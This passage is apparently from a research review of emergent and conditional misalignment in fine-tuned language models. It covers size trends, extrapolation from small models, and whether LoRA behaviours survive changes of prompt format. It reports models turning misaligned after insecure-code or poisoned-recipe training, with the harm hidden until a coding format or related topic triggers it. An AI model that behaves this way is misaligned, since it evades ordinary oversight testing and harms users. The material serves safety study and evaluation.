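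Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained rank-16 adapters on insecure code for four models of 1B to 3B parameters. Before training, each model put code or references to insecure code into 3% of its answers to 115 non-coding prompts. After training, the rate was between 37% and 66%. A model that answers an ordinary question with code is not necessarily malicious, and training on secure code might teach the same habit. The figures therefore show that narrow training changed answers to unrelated prompts, but not that the models became misaligned.

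The broadest challenge to the size trend is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained rank-32 adapters on eight models with 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

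This is lift divided by the largest possible rise in the rate, so it accounts for models that behaved badly before training. The table gives the average over all behaviours and datasets.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |

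Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, and the correlation in these figures is about −0.06. The two extreme scores may have special causes. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on general ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. In Qwen3.8-27B, the adapter covered the attention matrices in only 16 of 64 layers, because the others use a different mechanism. The training may therefore have affected that model less. Without those two models, scores still do not rise steadily from 4B to 32B, and the 70B model's score is only moderately higher.

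These results don't refute a threshold at 200B for insecure code. Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70B, used one seed, and averaged over datasets that may scale differently. Their insecure-code adapters averaged 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions that most researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, which agrees fairly well with Schreiber and Goldstein's weak results for smaller models. But the same adapters raised the discrimination score by 0.18, so insecure code did change these models in a way that those questions didn't detect. *Conditional misalignment* gives another reason to be cautious about near-zero scores, since some models misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data.

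A steady trend with size can also appear entirely below 200B. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), repeated training on their own outputs made the 0.6B Qwen3 model less willing to comply with harmful requests but larger Qwen3 models more willing, and the increase grew with each step up in size to 32B. The smaller models started out more compliant, so they had less room to get worse.

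### Extrapolating from two sizes

Even when a behaviour changes steadily with size, its value at a much larger size is hard to predict. For example, Shenoy and colleagues report that Qwen3 models with the introspection adapters described earlier gave correct descriptions 37.7% of the time at 0.6B and 77.3% at 14B. It is hard to predict the rate at 70B from these results.

One option is a straight line in the logarithm of size, which adds the same number of points each time the model doubles. With $N$ as the size in billions of parameters, the line through the two results is

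$$p(N) = 37.7 + 39.6 \times \frac{\ln(N/0.6)}{\ln(14/0.6)}$$

It rises by 8.7 points per doubling. Another option is a logistic curve, which multiplies the odds of a correct description by the same factor per doubling and can never pass 100%. With $p$ now written as a fraction, the curve through the same two results is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -0.222 + 0.548 \ln N$$

Each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.46. The two formulas agree perfectly at 0.6B and 14B, and then separate:

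| Size | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| 70B | 97.5% | 89.2% |
| 671B | 126% | 96.6% |

The line passes 100% at about 85B, so it must be wrong at some sizes, but that doesn't make the curve right. Two results aren't enough to choose between them. Shenoy and colleagues also ran a 4B model, but adding that result would hardly help, because the line and the curve differ by only 1.6 percentage points there and a change of seed could easily move the result by more than that.

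At 70B, the line predicts that the adapter would miss about 1 behaviour in 40, and the curve about 1 in 9. The predicted success rates differ by only 8 points, but the curve predicts about four times as many failures, which matters a lot to somebody who wants to use the adapter to find dangerous behaviour.

Extrapolation also magnifies errors in the original measurements. On the straight line, the prediction at 70B is 1.51 times the 14B result minus 0.51 times the 0.6B result. If the 14B figure were 5 points too high, the prediction would be 7.5 points too high. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with language models of 4 to 34 million parameters trained from scratch. They fitted curves to independent samples of 128 runs at each size. The curves agreed near the data but then diverged, because each implied a different final loss for a very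 large model.

Neither formula allows for a threshold, although other results suggest that one can occur. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports on a related task, in which a model must locate the sentence where researchers altered its internal activations. After training, a 1B Llama model did no better than chance (20%), while the 3B model reached about 65% and the 8B model about 88%. Somebody who had tried only the 1B model would probably have concluded that the training doesn't work.

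In Schreiber and Goldstein's Qwen3 results, the gap was 0.00 at 4B and 0.27 at 30B. A straight line in log size through those two points predicts a gap of about 0.54 at 235B, but the actual gap was 1.12, about twice as large. Neither smaller model had a significant gap, so a cautious researcher would have predicted no effect at 235B instead of extrapolating, and would have been even further off.

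### What small-model evidence can support

One affected model is enough to prove that an effect exists, so Haseeb and Tahir's 3B model rules out the idea that emergent misalignment needs hundreds of billions of parameters.

Small models are also good for studying mechanisms, because researchers can repeat an intervention many times. Haseeb and Tahir ranked the attention heads (separate units within each attention layer) by how strongly each contributed to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three adapters. On nine prompts, replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical adapter, 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and 41.7% to 11.1% for sport. Replacing random heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect.

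A larger model may not work the same way as a small one. Syed reduced code spillover in each model by subtracting a pattern from its internal activations. Patterns translated from one model to another also reduced it in 6 of 12 pairs, but random patterns did about as well. If a specific mechanism doesn't carry over even among models of 1B to 3B, there is little reason to assume that it will at 200B. Findings can be fragile within one model too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B and seemed to cure it with about 40 safe examples, after which the model resisted renewed bad training. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

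A harmful result in a small model also shows that the training data are dangerous for at least one model, so a developer should test carefully before using them on another. The rate of harmful behaviour could still be lower in a larger model. Among the Gemma models that Domingues and colleagues tested, the 31B model scored well under half as high as the 4B and 12B models, though it is also a newer release.

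If a small model doesn't show an effect, that is weak evidence that larger models won't. When a 4B model stays aligned after training on insecure code, the model may be too small, the training may have been too short, or the test may have used the wrong questions. The results above include a plausible example of each. Small models are also a poor guide to the size of an effect in larger models, as the Qwen3 prediction showed.

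Tests on smaller models also cannot establish that the largest models are safe, even when a protective measure works well in those tests. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a method for reducing misalignment that the researchers tuned on a 120B Nemotron model. The same set-up was ineffective at 30B. At 550B, it significantly reduced misalignment on unfamiliar prompts but not on prompts like those in training. The method worked best at the size it was tuned on, so the settings probably mattered more than size. A developer who tested only the 120B model would have seen good results, but the safeguard would have been unreliable on the 550B model.

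### The case for starting small

One argument for using small models is that nobody can explore properly at full size. Askin and colleagues needed 12 adapters per model to cover their grid of topics and tasks, and Domingues and colleagues trained 104, plus controls. The compute needed for a training run on a fixed dataset grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so one run at 70B takes about as much as nine at 8B. Those nine runs could cover several seeds and learning rates, and the team could use the results to decide which ideas to test at 70B.

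Lourie and colleagues make the best case for this approach. Researchers took nearly three years to settle where a language model's normalisation steps (which keep its internal numbers in a stable range) should go. Lourie and colleagues recovered the accepted answer from models of 4 to 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. They saw no trend when they tried 4 combinations of training settings per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

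If this also holds for adapters, a failed result from one run on a small model is particularly weak evidence. It may not hold, since larger models were generally the first to become unstable in O'Neill and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. Lourie and colleagues also restrict their method to comparing model designs trained on the same data. When the data change, researchers can no longer infer what a model can do from its loss. Research on emergent misalignment compares the effects of different training data, so Lourie and colleagues have not shown that small experiments work for it.

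Researchers can still reasonably use small models to choose which experiments to run on large ones. For instance, a team could check Askin and colleagues' finding about tasks and topics at 235B with two training runs, without repeating the whole grid. It could train one adapter on bad medical advice and a control on good medical advice, then test both on financial advice and on medical summaries. If the misalignment were stronger in the summaries, the pattern from the 7B–14B models would not have held at the larger size.

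## Does the behaviour survive a change of prompt format?

Suppose the team keeps its 8B model and its adapter, but a customer wants to send every request in JSON. Format transfer would mean that the model still asks about missing details. There is reason to expect trouble if all the training examples share one layout, because a model that has learned to ask only in that layout fits them as well as one that has learned to ask in any layout.

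Early experiments supported this worry. In *Preserving In-Context Learning Ability in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2022), researchers at Google found that a model fine-tuned on true-or-false questions also gave true-or-false answers to unrelated questions, which they called format specialisation. *ALERT* (2022), a study of reasoning in language models, found that fine-tuned models tended to overfit to the template of their training prompts. Those models are now several generations old, and recent experiments on behaviour the trainer intended, rather than side effects, have been more encouraging.

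### One training sentence, four test versions

The most direct test with adapters is *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, May 2026). Language models tend to return the same few answers when asked for something random. The researchers trained rank-16 adapters to correct this in 12 models of 0.6B to 27B from the Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and GPT-OSS families. Every training prompt used the same sentence to ask for exactly one random number, and nothing else, from a named probability distribution with given parameters. Only the distribution and its parameters varied, over 1,988 combinations.

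Each model had two adapters. The soft-target adapter learned from the correct probability of every possible next token. The hard-target adapter learned from numbers drawn at random from the distribution. Each draw gives less information than the full set of probabilities, so this adapter trained for about ten times as many steps.

The error measure compares the model's probabilities with the correct ones as it writes its answer. If $p$ is the part of the answer written so far, $q(v \mid p)$ is the correct probability that token $v$ comes next, and $\pi(v \mid p)$ is the model's probability, the error at that point is

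$$\ell(p) = \sum_v q(v \mid p)\,\log\frac{q(v \mid p)}{\pi(v \mid p)}$$

This error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Baldelli and colleagues average it over the positions in four sampled answers per prompt. For a fair coin with results written as 0 and 1, a model that gives the two digits probabilities of 90% and 10% has an error of 0.51 (using natural logarithms), and one that gives them 99.9% and 0.1% has an error of 2.76.

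The test used four versions of each prompt: the original sentence, one that kept the instruction in English but put the parameters in a JSON object, one that began with an irrelevant remark about the mild weather, and one that turned the instruction into a polite question. All the test prompts asked for kinds of distribution absent from the training data, so the reworded versions tested the adapters on a new distribution and a new wording at the same time.

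The table gives the errors for ten of the models. The arrows run from the original sentence to the JSON version.

| Model | No adapter, best of four versions | Soft-target adapter | Hard-target adapter | Worst result with either adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.20 | 0.83 → 1.09 | 0.84 → 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.38 | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.73 → 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.83 | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.51 |
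| Qwen3-8B | 3.29 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.96 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.22 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.25 | 0.47 → 0.64 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.43 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.10 | 0.37 → 0.40 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.24 | 0.94 → 0.85 | 1.33 → 1.37 | 1.38 |

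With either adapter, each of the 12 models did better on its worst version than it did on its best version without an adapter. For Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B and the two largest Gemma models, the errors on the four versions differed by at most 0.06.

JSON raised the error in 17 of the 20 comparisons in the table, typically by a small amount (about 0.02). The increase was larger for the smallest Qwen models. With the hard-target adapter, Qwen3-1.7B had an error of 1.10 in JSON and between 0.53 and 0.73 in the other versions. The JSON figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.38 to 2.44), and the soft-target adapter on the same model had an error of 0.58 in JSON. For Gemma-3-1B, the polite question was the hardest version, so small models may be sensitive to rewording in general rather than to JSON in particular.

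JSON also changed the baseline, reducing the error of the unadapted Qwen3-14B from 4.14 to 2.96. With the hard-target adapter, the error was 0.34 in both versions. The adapter therefore lowered the error by 3.80 with the original sentence and by 2.62 in JSON. The difference between these reductions comes from the baseline, so it isn't evidence that part of the behaviour failed to transfer.

The large gap between adapted and unadapted models calls for some caution, because the error measure also depends on how a model writes its numbers. For continuous distributions, the reference answers have five decimal places, as in training, so a base model that tends to write 3.5 instead of 3.50000 is penalised even if its numbers are well distributed. Half of the test prompts involve such distributions, so the adapters' advantage must partly come from learning the expected number of decimals. Baldelli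 and colleagues' main measure avoids this problem by comparing the spread of the numbers themselves with the ideal spread. With the original sentence, training typically reduced the error on this measure by a factor of two to four.

Comparisons between the four versions on one adapted model are less affected, because the adapter has learned the same number style whichever version the prompt uses. The evidence that the behaviour survives these changes is therefore quite good, but the changes are mild. Even the JSON version has an instruction in an English sentence, the usual chat template and a bare number as the answer.

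### From numbers to other kinds of answer

Baldelli and colleagues also gave the adapted models requests with no numbers in them, such as to name a random city or animal. Without an adapter, 10.9% of Qwen3-14B's answers to repeated requests were distinct. The soft-target adapter raised this to 49.1% and the hard-target adapter to 35.9%. Variety rose significantly in 8 of the 12 models with both adapters, but fell in Qwen3-0.6B and the two Llama models.

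The adapters caused more problems on tasks that needed longer answers. In one test, the models had to write medical multiple-choice questions and spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D. The soft-target adapter made the spread more even in most models, but in seven models it also reduced the share of outputs that were usable questions. On 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 62% correct to 2% with the soft-target adapter and 3% with the hard-target one. Qwen3-14B rose from 86% to 90% with the soft-target adapter and 88% with the hard-target one.

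Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made some models answer too briefly. If so, this is a milder form of format specialisation, in which an adapter can work well with a new prompt wording while its training answers still affect how the model responds to other tasks.

### From Lean tool calls to other tools

For a model that uses tools, a change of format can also mean a new syntax for calling them. Chung, Lin and colleagues studied this in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (April 2026), using Goedel-Prover-V2, a version of Qwen3-32B that writes proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Its developers had trained it on about 1.8 million formal mathematics examples, and it had almost stopped calling tools. On the main part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests calls to tools such as weather services and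 databases, its accuracy was 4.6%, compared with 89.4% for the original Qwen3-32B.

Chung and colleagues then fine-tuned all of its weights, without an adapter, on 100 examples of searching a library of Lean theorems. Accuracy on the leaderboard rose to 83.8%, although those examples included none of the leaderboard's tools. With 18,000 examples, accuracy was slightly lower, at 80.2%.

They describe this as transfer from XML-style calls to JSON calls, but the main change was to the wrapping around each call. According to the system prompt they print, the Lean model received its tool description as JSON and wrote each call as a JSON object between XML tags.

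The original Qwen3-32B could also already call tools, and 100 examples were enough to bring the ability back. This looks much more like elicitation than teaching. A behaviour that a model first learned in one tool syntax might not transfer as easily to another.

The recovery had a serious gap on leaderboard requests that none of the available tools can handle, where the right response is to call no tool.

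| Model | Correct when a tool is needed | Correct when no tool applies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | 89.4% | 80.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 before the new training | 4.6% | 95.8% |
| After 100 Lean examples | 83.8% | 21.7% |
| After 1,000 | 83.5% | 36.3% |
| After 18,000 | 80.2% | 49.2% |

The 95.8% is not impressive, since a model that almost never calls tools will nearly always be right when no tool applies. After training on 100 examples, the model called a tool in most of the cases where it should not have. Chung and colleagues think this is probably because every training example included a useful tool call, so the model had no examples where the correct response was to make no call.

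The same could happen to the team's adapter if all its training requests lack a detail. In a new format, the model might ask for missing information even when the request is complete. A format test needs both complete and incomplete requests to detect this.

### Small edits that matter and small edits that don't

Lv, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) made more controlled changes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about places in Beijing by calling 12 tools, for example to look up coordinates or ticket prices. They trained one version on worked examples through full fine-tuning and another through reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own attempts for correct answers and correct formatting. Neither version used an adapter. Accuracy on the ordinary test was about 29% before training, 82% after fine-tuning and 91% after reinforcement learning.

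The table gives the share of that accuracy each trained model kept after a change. Where there is a range, the researchers ran the test three times, changing a different tool each time.

| Change at test time | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The key that holds a tool's parameters has a new name | 99% | 101% |
| Tools return results in a different notation | 100% | 99% |
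| A tool's name becomes a synonym | 92–99% | 96–100% |
| A tool's name gains an extra word or digit | 81–99% | 98–100% |
| A tool's name becomes a random code | 73–83% | 87–100% |
| Questions and tools move to a medical setting | 72% | 96% |

The first two rows are the closest to a pure change of format, and both models handled them almost perfectly. But the edits were slight. In the printed examples, the key "args" becomes "arguments", and the word "is" replaces the colon before a location in a result. Lv and colleagues also mention Markdown tables and text logs as possible result formats, which would be a harder test than their example.

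Changing tool names caused much more trouble. Inserting a "1" into the name of the tool for adult ticket prices reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 82% to 67%, while the reinforcement-learning model lost less than a point. Lv and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model tended to keep calling tools by their old names. Each tool always had the same name in the worked examples, so the model could do well by remembering it and ignoring the list of tools in the prompt.

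They argue that reinforcement learning avoids this because the model is penalised for invalid calls, and so has to attend to what each tool does. That is plausible, but fine-tuning also used a learning rate 30 times higher and ran for 800 steps, compared with 280 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may simply have changed the model less, preserving more of Qwen's original ability to read tool descriptions. Fine-tuning at several lower learning rates would help separate these explanations.

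Both models kept only about 48% of their accuracy when the researchers swapped each tool's inputs and outputs. This changes the task as well as its presentation, so the result is weak evidence about format transfer, but a real move to a new tool-use scaffold could easily change both.

The fine-tuned model, which was trained only on tasks that succeeded, also had a weakness like the one in Goedel-Prover-V2. When a necessary tool failed and there was no alternative, it declined to answer in 0.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% before training.

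### Does LoRA make a model less dependent on format?

Both tool experiments changed all the weights, so they don't show whether LoRA makes a model more or less dependent on its training format than full fine-tuning does. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues partly answer this in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026). They trained two 400-million-parameter models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. One was a decoder, which generates text from left to right like the other models discussed here. The other was an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and doesn't generate any.

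"Task format" here means the type of answer. In the first type, a small added classifier (a head) picks one of two labels. In the second, the model writes a one-word verdict, and in the third it writes the verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The experiment tests whether the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends on the answer type. Each type had its own training runs, so the results don't show whether an adapter trained for one type works with another.

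The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe prompts and accuracy on unsafe ones. Each is a mean over 15 seeds, or 9 where the model also gives a reason. The last two columns show results for test prompts written entirely in capital letters.

| Model and answer type | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, capitals | Full fine-tuning, capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, head | 78.0 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 57.6 |
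| Decoder, verdict | 78.7 | 81.3 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7 | 82.6 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| Encoder, head | 82.6 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 75.3 |

On the decoder, LoRA trailed by about 2.7 points with a head or a verdict, but the gap disappeared when the model also learned to give a reason. Alderete and colleagues had expected the gap to widen as the answers became longer. The content of the reasons mattered. Adding a fixed sentence of similar length after every verdict did not help LoRA, while reasons written for other prompts with the same label gave about 60% of the gain that the prompts' own reasons gave.

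Some of the gap came from LoRA's learning rate. On the encoder, a search found that both methods did best at a quarter of the original rate. After retraining at those rates, LoRA scored 84.4 and full fine-tuning 84.1. The decoder had no such search, but LoRA's verdict-only score rose by 1.7 points at half the original rate. Part of the four-point gain from adding a reason may therefore be due to a poor learning rate in the verdict-only model.

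Alderete and colleagues also tested eight combinations of spaces, line breaks and quotation marks in the prompts. On the encoder, full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA stayed between 2.0 and 2.2 points. Capital letters had a much larger effect, although they rarely change a prompt's meaning. They change how words are split into tokens, and every model lost between 8 and 23 points. The loss was smaller with full fine-tuning on the encoder and with LoRA on the decoder with a head, and it was similar for both methods on the other models. The decoders trained to give reasons lost the least under both methods.

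These results give no general reason to expect an adapter to be more or less dependent on format than a fully fine-tuned model. Alderete and colleagues planned a more informative test that varied the fixed text around each prompt, but a mistake in the scoring software left the original text in place around each new version. They didn't repeat the test because they had kept no trained weights and would have had to retrain the models.

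### Which format changes are still untested

The evidence so far covers only some of the changes that the team's customer might make.

| Change | Tested by | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | Baldelli and colleagues | LoRA |
| Parameters in JSON | Baldelli and colleagues | LoRA |
| Tool-call syntax | Chung and colleagues, Lv and colleagues | Full fine-tuning; reinforcement learning on all weights |
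| Tool names | Lv and colleagues | Full fine-tuning; reinforcement learning on all weights |
| Spacing, quotation marks and capitals | Alderete and colleagues | LoRA and full fine-tuning |
| Answer type, same adapter | Baldelli and colleagues | LoRA |
| Answer type, new training for each | Alderete and colleagues | LoRA and full fine-tuning |

None of the four projects put a whole request into JSON or XML, changed a model's chat template after attaching an adapter, or moved a LoRA adapter into a new tool-use scaffold. The chat template is worth testing separately, because the wrong one can badly degrade a model's performance even without an adapter.

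The behaviours are also quite narrow. Drawing random numbers, calling the right tool and labelling prompts all have answers that a program can check. Asking for a missing detail depends on noticing that something is absent. A JSON request might make that easier, because an empty field is conspicuous, or harder, because the model may treat the object as complete. On present evidence, the team could expect its adapter to keep working when the instruction is reworded or parameters are in JSON, especially on a model of 8B or more. It would still have to test requests written entirely in JSON inside someone else's scaffold, or train on several formats from the start.

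## Can a side effect stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data?

Baldelli and colleagues wanted their adapters' behaviour to persist when prompts were reworded, and it mostly did. But if a harmful side effect appears only when a prompt resembles the training data, a team that tests its model in ordinary chat will miss it. Users whose prompts resemble that data will still get harmful answers.

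Misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data is called conditional misalignment. It is a form of the emergent misalignment described earlier, and the main evidence for it comes from the April 2026 paper *Conditional misalignment*.

### Insecure code and a Python string

The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data in proportions from 0% to 100%. For the chat data, they took users' requests from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4.1 answer them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture with three seeds, then asked each model eight questions, 100 times each. None of the questions was about code. They included how to make a quick buck and what the model would do as ruler of the world.

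Each model answered the questions both without a system prompt and with one telling it to fill in a template and write its answer as a string, Python's data type for text. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the training mix | GPT-4o, ordinary chat | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, ordinary chat | GPT-4.1, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
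| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with the Python instruction, so fine-tuning on a 20% mix raised the rate by about 22 points. Testing the same weights only in ordinary chat would have shown an increase of less than half a point.

Cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the Python instruction by only 2.7 points, and some misalignment remained when insecure code made up 5% of the data. For some questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares. The researchers trained extra seeds to check this pattern, and it doesn't seem to be noise.

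Mixing in harmless data may help hide the problem. In the mixed data, every flawed answer follows a coding request and every good answer follows a chat request. A model that behaves badly only around code fits both kinds of example, while one that behaves badly everywhere fits the chat examples poorly. The researchers suggest something similar. They propose that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that harmless data mainly reduce the general change.

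They also tried other code-related prompts. In GPT-4o, putting the question inside an unfinished web program or a fill-in template tended to produce more misalignment than telling the model that the user was a professional Python programmer. Code formatting therefore seems to have been a stronger trigger than a mention of programming.

A trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. Tests that varied only the layout of the prompts would have missed this.

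### Does more training remove it?

A developer who discovers the problem might train the model further on harmless data. The researchers tried this with models trained only on insecure code. After 10,000 harmless chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in ordinary chat. With the Python instruction, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate in ordinary chat.

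That ratio makes the result seem worse than it is. Three models answering eight questions 100 times each produce 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about 10 answers. The insecure dataset has roughly 6,000 examples, more than a third of all the fine-tuning data in this experiment, yet the rate was far lower than in the mixed training with 20% insecure code. Harmless data seem to reduce misalignment much more when they come after the bad data than when the two are mixed, even if they don't remove it completely. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also kept some misalignment under the coding prompt, and so did a model trained on a different set of harmless data.

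Which model wrote the training answers can also matter. Training is on-policy when a model learns from its own answers, and off-policy when it learns from another model's. The researchers tested the difference mainly in experiments on inoculation prompting, a method that adds a prompt during training to request or excuse the bad behaviour. People who use this method hope the model will link the behaviour to that prompt and behave well without it.

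In one set of experiments, models were trained on confident but wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the eight unrelated questions when the models were tested with the same system prompt.

| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
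| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

On-policy training helped the first two models and made almost no difference to Qwen. (GPT-4.1 had a shorter system prompt, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the others.)

How the researchers selected answers may explain the exception. A model learns little from exact copies of its usual output, so for the DeepSeek and Qwen runs they discarded any answer that was longer than eight words or had a word beginning with "s". The remaining answers may not have been typical of the model that wrote them. In a later experiment, they collected answers from five models and ranked them by their probability under the model being trained. For Qwen, misalignment was 2.7% after training on the most probable answers and 15.8% after training on those ranked fourth. For DeepSeek, it rose from 0.2% to 8.7%. An answer's probability under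 the model being trained may therefore matter more than which model wrote it.

On-policy training worked best when users asked for insecure code to teach a security course. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 8.0% of unrelated questions with similar classroom wording after training on another model's code, and to none after training on its own. Without inoculation, when the training requests didn't excuse the insecure code, on-policy training halved the rate in ordinary chat, from 57.7% to 28.7%, but the rate was still 44.5% with the classroom wording. These results give little reason to expect that training on a model's own answers would fix the mixed-data problem.

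Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate. When DeepSeek learned from Qwen's wrong trivia answers, its rate under the training prompt was 3.1% with Qwen's reasoning included and 6.3% without it.

### Were these models trained with adapters?

The researchers fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's service. The paper doesn't state whether that service trains an adapter or all the weights, and people outside OpenAI can't easily find out. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains that Microsoft uses LoRA for fine-tuning on its cloud platform, but that is a different service. The GPT results therefore show that fine-tuning can cause misalignment that stays hidden until a prompt's format resembles the training data, but they don't show that training an adapter can.

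The LoRA experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1 described earlier, which used Thinking Machines Lab's training service Tinker, fills much of this gap because it produced the same pattern as in the GPT models. Mixing bad advice about computer security into the chat data also produced the pattern, but there the trigger was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner, which is neither a coding format nor obviously suspicious. Even training on about 43,000 harmless examples after the insecure code did not entirely remove the effect of the coding prompt. The paper gives a rank of 32 for the trivia adapters but no rank for the mixing experiments.

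Conditional misalignment can therefore occur in an adapter-trained model, at least in a very large one. The smallest model the researchers trained was Qwen3-32B, which they used only in the inoculation experiments. It is unknown whether a side effect would stay hidden in the same way in an 8B model. Training a model of that size on insecure code might produce too little emergent misalignment for a test to detect.

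### The same content in another training format

In an August 2026 experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues changed the format of the training data instead of the test. They rewrote datasets of bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, and a dataset of insecure code as conversations in which a user asks for programming advice. For example, a question about the model's favourite kind of music became a request for a function that returns it, and the function returned the original answer, out-of-tune recorder solos.

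Changing the format reduced emergent misalignment in every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average. This is presumably a relative reduction, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 9.5%. The paper shows results for individual models only in a chart, and the average could hide large differences between them.

Li and colleagues argue that advice-style training has more effect because it looks more like the test questions. Their results for the two datasets they turned into code fit this explanation. But they also report a weaker effect after turning insecure code into advice, which should have made the data more like the test questions. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself, for instance if it made the examples less natural or the harm less obvious.

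The models trained on code-style medical advice may instead have been just as misaligned as the others, but only when asked for code. All the models answered the usual questions in ordinary chat, where the GPT models above also looked safe. Repeating the test with the Python instruction would help show whether the format weakened the side effect or hid it.

Li and colleagues also compared how the datasets changed the models internally. For each trained model, they extracted a misalignment direction, a pattern in its activations that separates misaligned answers from others. In Qwen2.5-32B, changing the format of the training data altered this direction more than changing the subject did. Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes, both in chat form, produced very similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.80. The same medical advice in chat form and in code form produced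 directions with a similarity of only 0.46.

### Can anyone predict which prompts are dangerous?

Li and colleagues propose a way to estimate the risk before training. They run the untrained model on a test prompt $x$ and record its activations $h(x)$ at a middle layer. They do the same for the training prompts and take the average, $\mu$. The distance between the prompt and the training data is

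$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h(x), \mu)$$

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested this on 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. The trained models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. There was almost no such relationship before training. The paper also reports that a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

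The correlation is less useful for judging a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest. These 12 models were also fully fine-tuned rather than trained with adapters.

Distance did not predict the effect of small changes in form. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of eight standard questions, in 200 different ways. This hardly changed the meaning, but the spread in harmfulness averaged between 51.5 and 74.1 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. The correlation between harmfulness and distance was at most 0.12 in absolute value for the three models they analysed. A more detailed predictor, fitted to the trained model's answers to other prompts, reached correlations between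 0.53 and 0.75, but a team can fit it only after training the model.

So a tester can get some idea of which subjects are risky, but a harmless answer to one version of a prompt doesn't guarantee a harmless answer to another.

### Chunky post-training

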